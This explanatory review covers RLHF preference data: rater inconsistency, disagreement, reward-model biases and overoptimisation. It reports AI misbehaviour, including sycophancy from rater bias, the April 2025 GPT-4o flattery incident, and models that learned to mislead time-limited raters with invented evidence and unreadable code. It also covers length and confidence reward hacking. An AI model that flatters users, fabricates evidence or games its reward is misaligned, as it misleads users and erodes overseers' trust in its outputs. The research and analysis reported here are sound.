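To find out whether a person has a settled view, researchers have to ask them twice, because disagreement between people doesn't show this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which was written with access to stored facts about their lives. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

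They chose the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called a response "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time. For "slightly better", the rate was 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers left these pairs out when they tested their reward model. With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 78%, even if the comparisons were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the comparisons come from only ten people.

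A repeat rate of 68% could arise in two quite different ways. If raters have a settled preference on every pair and each choice matches it 80% of the time, two choices agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they instead have a firm preference on 36% of pairs, always follow it, and choose at random on the rest, two choices agree with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Enough repetition would reveal a preference on every pair in the first case, but on only 36% of pairs in the second. Distinguishing the two cases takes more than one repeat. If raters judged every pair five times, all five answers would match on 33% of pairs in the first case and on 40% in the second.

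Raters who want the same thing can still disagree because they make mistakes. If two raters have the same preferences but each independently chooses the wrong option a fifth of the time, they will agree on only 68% of pairs. Agreement of around 60% is therefore weak evidence that people want very different things.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine ratings. Its argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Later experiments found that people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate".

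The paper sorts ratings into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chat responses on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scored the same response to the same prompt on different occasions.

| Type | What is behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
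| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, in this case still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

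Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and eliciting constructed preferences more carefully. Artefacts require a better questionnaire or better screening. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

They propose four consistency tests to tell the types apart. A developer can show a rater the same item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two responses, or compare the rater's answers on different items that involve the same value. Someone with a genuine preference should answer much the same each time. None of these tests can detect that raters interpret a word differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently.

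In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. The table covers the 44 cases in which prompt, response and model were all identical. The 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of these 44 contradictions, not of all ratings. The researchers assigned the types by judgement. They classed all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about such content, so the strong link they report between content and type is partly a result of how they assigned the types.

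In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Raters were much more consistent on two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, where only 5% of the gaps exceeded 30 points. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could dispute some of those decisions.

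The most consequential finding, from Ghafouri and colleagues, is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. They measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation in random sets of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. Because the less consistent raters were more lenient, adding more of them would not cancel out the difference.

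The 13 points are the gap in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the paper describes them as the shift from filtering. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half, but also on 11 when it came from the less consistent half, so some of the instability comes simply from changing a small panel. The measure of inconsistency is also indirect, because a rater who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme will give widely varying scores without contradicting themselves.

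The researchers could not predict who would be inconsistent from age, politics, education or psychological traits, and the harm theme accounted for more of the variation than the individual rater did. Screening out a few bad raters would therefore probably not solve the problem. The researchers still think that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that the usual comparison captures them. They doubt this for value-laden, ambiguous or unfamiliar questions, such as whether a response is politically neutral or appropriate.

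### What a single score leaves out

Suppose someone asks whether to quit a secure job and open a bakery, and ten people score three responses from 1 to 5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | ten 3s | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mildly encouraging | six 3s, four 4s | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Strongly encouraging | six 5s, four 1s | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

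The two encouraging responses have the same average score, although four of the ten people gave one of them the lowest possible score. A majority label loses even more information, because it records only that the strongly encouraging response beat the balanced one, as it would if all ten people had preferred it.

A soft label keeps the proportion, 0.6, and training a Bradley–Terry model on it moves the gap between the two responses' scores towards log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The target would be the same if all ten people were nearly indifferent and each chose the encouraging response 60% of the time, so a small gap doesn't show whether people are divided or indifferent.

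Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority did not fix this. A policy trained on such a model gets as much reward for siding with one camp as for avoiding an obvious mistake. They then trained models to predict a mean and a variance for each response. On MultiPref, accuracy at picking the preferred response stayed at 66%, while the score for telling divisive pairs from agreed ones rose from 0.46 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. These models still miss much of the disagreement.

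One difficulty is mathematical. If a response's value to a randomly chosen person follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale of either.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra yes-or-no labels per response are enough in principle to recover the mean and standard deviation of its scores. One label records whether the response clears a low bar, and the other whether it clears a high bar. For example, if scores are normally distributed and the bars are at 2 and 4, a response that 84% of judgements place above the low bar and 16% above the high bar has a mean of 3 and a standard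 deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2.

The results are mixed. With MultiPref as training data and bars set by a DeepSeek model, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80.4%, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it was slightly lower, at 58.2% against 59.3%. The extra labels came from other AI models rather than people, so some of the gain may simply come from those models' knowledge. When Fang and colleagues used their model to select responses, penalising high variance improved the results, as measured by a separate reward model. In the bakery example, such a penalty would rank the mildly encouraging response first and the strongly encouraging one last.

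Variance among raters measures how much they disagree, but not why. Four raters who object on principle can produce the same variance as four who click at random.

### Noise, pluralism or a faulty questionnaire

Developers who filter out pairs that raters disagree on treat the disagreement mainly as noise. Wang and colleagues reason that a wide spread in the remaining raters' judgements means the task was too subjective or the raters missed something important. Reward models trained on their filtered data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, roughly ten points above the previous best. The dataset also had specialist raters and harder, more varied prompts, so the score doesn't show how much the filtering contributed. The drawback is that filtering removes the pairs on which people's tastes or values differ most. Clearer criteria reduce the need for filtering but don't eliminate it. Jin, Yuan and colleagues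 (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, had three PhD students judge responses against written criteria and still discarded 15% of instances because of conflicting preferences.

Zhang and colleagues take the pluralist position that most disagreement reflects legitimate differences a model should represent. They examined divided pairs from both of their datasets and concluded that matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified request had influenced over 75% of them. Length contributed to about four in ten, and factual or other errors to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. This evidence is limited because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses. They didn't ask the raters again, so they couldn't tell whether two raters had different tastes or whether each rater's preference for long or short answers changed from week to week. The psychiatrists' consistent,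 reasoned disagreement is better evidence for pluralism, although there were only three of them.

The third view is that the problem lies in how the question is asked. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites decades of survey research in which the wording and order of questions changed people's answers, especially on matters of opinion rather than fact. A richer noise model, with separate parameters for each rater and item, might account for these effects. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a rating with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering or reweighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

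All three views may be right about different parts of one dataset. Each predicts something different when a developer goes back to the raters:

| Cause of disagreement | Same rater, same item, later | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Usually the same answer, with scattered reversals | Disagreement shrinks when raters take more care |
| Different values | The same answer | Raters agree on what the responses are like and still choose differently |
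| Different readings of a word | The same answer | Disagreement shrinks once the instructions define the word |
| No view | The answer often changes | Many raters choose "no preference" if they can |

De Langis and colleagues tracked how raters read by blurring the text so that they had to uncover it with the mouse. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and went back and forth between the two responses more often. Their disagreement therefore looks more like indecision than a clash of firm opinions. Raters also skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially one they went on to reject, so some may have missed errors or improvements there.

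Few existing datasets allow the most useful of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same response twice. Adding repeats to a new dataset is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

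## How do raters' mistakes turn into model behaviour?

When raters make mistakes at random, the reward model's scores move closer together but usually stay in the right order. When the mistakes mostly favour the same kind of response, the order can change, and training then pushes the policy towards that kind of response.

Suppose a model can respond to the false claim about the Great Wall again in only two ways, by correcting it or by wrongly agreeing with the user. The starting model agrees 20% of the time. Of 100 careful raters, 80 would choose the correction. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 labels differ from the careful choice, either at random or always in favour of the agreeable answer.

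| Labels | Votes for the correction | Correction's lead in reward | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80 | 1.39 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 40 random errors | 56 | 0.24 | 16% | 9% |
| 40 errors favouring agreement | 40 | −0.41 | 27% | 56% |

Random errors flip 32 of the 80 votes for the correction and 8 of the 20 votes against it, so the correction still wins by 56 to 44. Training still makes the model agree less, but more slowly. A developer could compensate by lowering β, since noisy labels at β = 0.17 give the same policy as clean labels at β = 1. More labels also help. With 100 comparisons at these odds, chance alone would put the agreeable answer ahead about one time in ten, but with 1,000 this would almost never happen.

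Both remedies make things worse when raters' errors consistently favour one kind of answer. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 doubles the rate of agreement, and collecting more labels from the same raters only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

Random errors still do some harm. If 40% of labels flip at random, even a response that everyone would choose wins only 60% of comparisons, so its lead in reward can't exceed 0.41, however bad the alternative is. Avoiding a dangerous mistake then adds less than twice as much reward as avoiding a fault that 80% of raters mind.

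### Reward models that contradict their labels

A reward model that averages out random errors must contradict some of the labels it was trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The version trained on these pairs gave the human's choice the higher score in 74% of them, compared with 57% for the version that had not been trained on them.

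The trained model ranked the responses differently from the human in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version's ranking had matched the human's, and training reversed it.

Some of these contradictions may be improvements on the human labels. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels supported the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with the human, but in only 34% of those where both disagreed. The reward model's 74% match with the human labels is also probably higher than a second person's would be, given the 59% that de Langis and colleagues found for new raters, although the reward model had the advantage of training on those labels.

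Two models can also share a bias, so GPT-4 Turbo's agreement doesn't prove that the reward model was right. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model tended to contradict the human choice more often, and averaging doesn't remove this kind of error.

### From a rater's bias to an agreeable model

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2022), among others, as finding that it tends to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues (2023) linked it to raters' labels. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters in Anthropic's data were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness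 for agreement. The raters' preference remained after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a bias reaches the policy. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can show whether raters favour agreement. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing response to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), then average the log-odds over all mixed pairs.

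If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing minus the mean reward for correcting. When the difference is positive, light optimisation makes the policy more agreeable, by the covariance rule. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the conclusion still holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

The gap can be negative even if agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, because the tenth response's very negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine.

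Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

One study tested how often reward models favour agreement. It used factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and had the user either suggest an answer or challenge the model's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar rates for three open reward models of very different sizes. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

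These figures may partly reflect differences in style. The researchers obtained the two groups of responses by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive responses may have sounded warmer or more assured. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models are biased towards answers the user suggests. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion, then added a suggestion and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer. Most of the newer models did better than an older one based on DeBERTa, but none was free of the bias.

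| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by finding and deleting a direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to agreement. This reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but with side effects such as less agreement with correct ones. Agreement itself is not the fault, since a reward model should score it highly when the user is correct.

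### A penalty on agreement

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose takes this into account by penalising agreement only on prompts where the user's belief is false. They look for the policy that stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing with the user no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

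λ = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

In the earlier example with three responses, the agreeable answer has a reward of 2, the plain correction 0 and the polite correction 1. At β = 1, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 1.64, so λ is 1.50. Subtracting λ lowers the agreeable answer's reward to 0.50, and its probability under the ideal policy falls from 53% to 20%, the same as before training. The plain correction gets 30% and the polite one 50%, so the policy keeps the raters' preference for politeness but not their preference for agreement.

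The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce the sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a program that detects when a user holds a false belief and when a response endorses it. Such a detector makes mistakes, and the policy could learn to exploit them, for instance by implying agreement through selective framing. Calculating λ for every prompt takes too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not train a model with it, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

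### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI normally trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,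 says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on sets of test prompts and then offered it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

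By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

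Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy when the person rating a response also wrote the prompt, as is the case with thumbs-up feedback. The episode fits their conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because the update changed several things at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the new signal.

### Three minutes to check an answer

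Raters can also favour an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

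The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' responses. The other was trained on human judgements of arguments about such stories. For programming, they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
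|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any setting, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports from the same results that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Laziness doesn't explain the raters' errors, because they used the full three minutes on the stories before and after the model's training. After training, they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

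After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as official-looking statistics. Their incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, accuracy did improve and the models misled raters far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the set-up exaggerates the effect. On the story questions, the reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy was usually given only the beginning of the story, cut off so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, the same as guessing.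 Training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the argument, because the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why accuracy did not improve, but something else in the original set-up contributed to the decline.

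This retest covered one of the three settings and did not include human raters. The truncation was less severe in the programming task, where the limits cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from members of the original team. They say that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

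The experiment shows that real people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a reward that could not check those answers. We can't infer much from it about how much this happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they stress that the clearest case in a real product came from user feedback, which differs from the judgements of hired raters.

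### Length and confident tone

Raters are tempted to judge an answer by its length, because a long answer looks thorough and takes time to check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that responses grew steadily longer during RLHF, and that length alone explained a large part of the improvement in reward. People also approve flawed responses if they sound assertive, according to Hosking and colleagues (2023), cited by Wen and colleagues.

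Developers of newer reward models have chosen their training data to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues tested the result on school mathematics, using correct solutions of about 170 words, longer versions of about 480 words, and incorrect solutions. The older DeBERTa model picked the correct solution over an incorrect one far more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models were instead more likely to score a short incorrect solution above a correct one when the correct one was long, so their developers had overcorrected.

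The preference for confident answers remains. All five reward models gave a wrong answer a higher score when it expressed no doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such a reward learns to leave out expressions of doubt, including justified ones.

Deleting a direction from the reward model's activations worked fairly well for length and expressed doubt, but not for sycophancy. It reduced the first two biases, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell by less than one percentage point.

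A cruder correction can fix one problem and cause another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used a recent reward model to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in the response. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

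The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes up words, and that the reward model favours confident answers anyway. Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others, because telling people that they are wrong seems to take more words. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

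A standard benchmark can't detect this kind of substitution, because it scores a fixed set of responses and the trained policy writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it, even with perfect knowledge of true quality. To tell them apart, a developer has to train or select with the corrected reward and then measure other traits in the output. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported measurements to rule out substitution.

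### Is approval what users want?

If people rate agreeable and confident answers highly, perhaps they want such answers, and it is presumptuous to call their choice a mistake. That view is reasonable for matters of taste, such as a preference for long answers or a warm tone.

It doesn't fit the raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They had a financial reason to judge correctly, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training. Their approval reflected what they believed about an answer after three minutes, not whether they would want it if they knew it was false.

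*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that satisfaction and misleading language both increased after RLHF. More than 80% of responses then received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. In tests about marketplace products, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became more frequent, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, between about 4% and 10%. These results don't show how many satisfied users would have changed their minds if they had learned that they were misled.

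To settle that, researchers would have to ask the same people again after they had acted on an answer or learned that it was wrong. Wen and colleagues showed each rater a question only once. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but neither of its accounts gives figures comparing early ratings with later ones. The GPT-4o episode comes closest to such a comparison, because users in the trial liked the model but OpenAI concluded after two days of wider use that something was wrong. OpenAI based that judgement on user feedback and its own monitoring, not on second ratings from the people who had liked the model at first.

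## How much do more data, better labels and stronger optimisation help?

Optimising harder against a reward model improves a policy up to a point and then makes it worse. More comparisons allow more optimisation before the policy gets worse, but with steeply diminishing returns. According to one recent theory, doubling a set of 10,000 comparisons raises the best attainable gain by only about 4%. Better labels can help more, especially when raters have the time and tools to check the answers.

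### Quality rises, then falls

Finding the turning point requires measuring the true quality of a policy's responses at many stages of training, and asking people each time is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

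The small models' scores kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then stalled and fell, which is overoptimisation. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

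Larger reward models had a smaller b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

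A score can go wrong in several ways, two of which matter most here. The first is noise. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and the two have the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true quality, because half of its lead comes from the error. Noise of this kind makes the gains in quality smaller than the gains in score, but it can't make quality fall.

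The fall occurs because the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well after the extra length has stopped being useful.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

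### What another comparison buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Leaving out some constants, it is

best attainable gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget (how far the policy may move from the starting model) and σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible responses.

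The rule follows from how slowly the best of many random draws improves as the number of draws grows. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 responses is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. In the theory, they give no information about any other response, so no method can do better than choose the best of those 2M. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because a policy with budget K can search through roughly e^K responses. The lower of the two limits determines the gain. Aouad and colleagues prove this upper bound and construct a procedure that comes within a factor of about 1.41 of it when M and K are large.

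Suppose a developer has M = 10,000 comparisons and the KL budget is not the constraint. The gain is then proportional to the square root of log M, which is 3.03. With 20,000 comparisons the square root is 3.15, an increase of about 4%. To raise the gain by a factor of 1.41, the developer would have to double log M, which means squaring M to 100 million comparisons.

The same rule determines how far to optimise. The KL budget should grow in step with log M, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one increases the risk of overoptimisation without raising the attainable gain.

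The full bound also includes a quantity p, which reduces the useful amount of data from M to pM. The theory imagines one large pool of responses, each of which suits any given prompt with probability p. A comparison helps with a new prompt only if the responses in it could also answer that prompt. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons count as only 100, and the square root of the logarithm falls from 3.03 to 2.15. Doubling the data now raises the gain by 7%, and raising it by a factor of 1.41 takes a million comparisons. Increasing p from 0.01 to 1 would help as much as collecting a hundred times more data. Aouad and colleagues don't estimate p for any real dataset. They describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts, and a real reward model generalises in ways that a single number can't capture.

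In their experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the training data for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The data consisted of 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena. The researchers then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised either by best-of-N or by reweighting the responses with the exponential formula. They recorded the highest gold score reached with each reward model.

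A curve based on √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R²). It still explained 95 to 96% when the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels.

This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weak evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model with clean labels and best-of-N, the R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for plain log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels, plain log M fitted this reward model slightly better. Each curve also had a free starting level, so the 4% figure follows from the theory and was not measured. The researchers added data by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt, so the results don't show how much extra judgements on the same prompts would help.

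The simulated rater is a bigger limitation. The gold model defines quality, so if it scores flattery highly, flattery counts as an improvement. The errors in the noisy condition were random, so the experiment doesn't cover biases that raters share, which more labels reinforce. Gao and colleagues name the same gap as the main limitation of their own study, since real raters sometimes choose responses that only appear to be what they want.

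Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. In the earlier experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a developer can't simply use log M as the KL budget for a PPO run.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

Labels collected on the starting model's responses become less relevant as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels of this kind need not lead to the best policy. If a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, training makes it accurate on the kinds of responses that are common in its data, while optimisation moves the policy towards other kinds.

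The direct remedy is to ask raters about the policy's new responses, as Anthropic did roughly weekly in 2022. Gao and colleagues derive from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so four rounds instead of one would add 1.4 × b × d. They assume that a and b stay the same from round to round, but did not test this.

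Ackermann and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no new labels. They retrained the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy was more likely to write, and then measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. On Reddit summaries, a gold model scored a small model's responses higher than the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time after two rounds of retraining.

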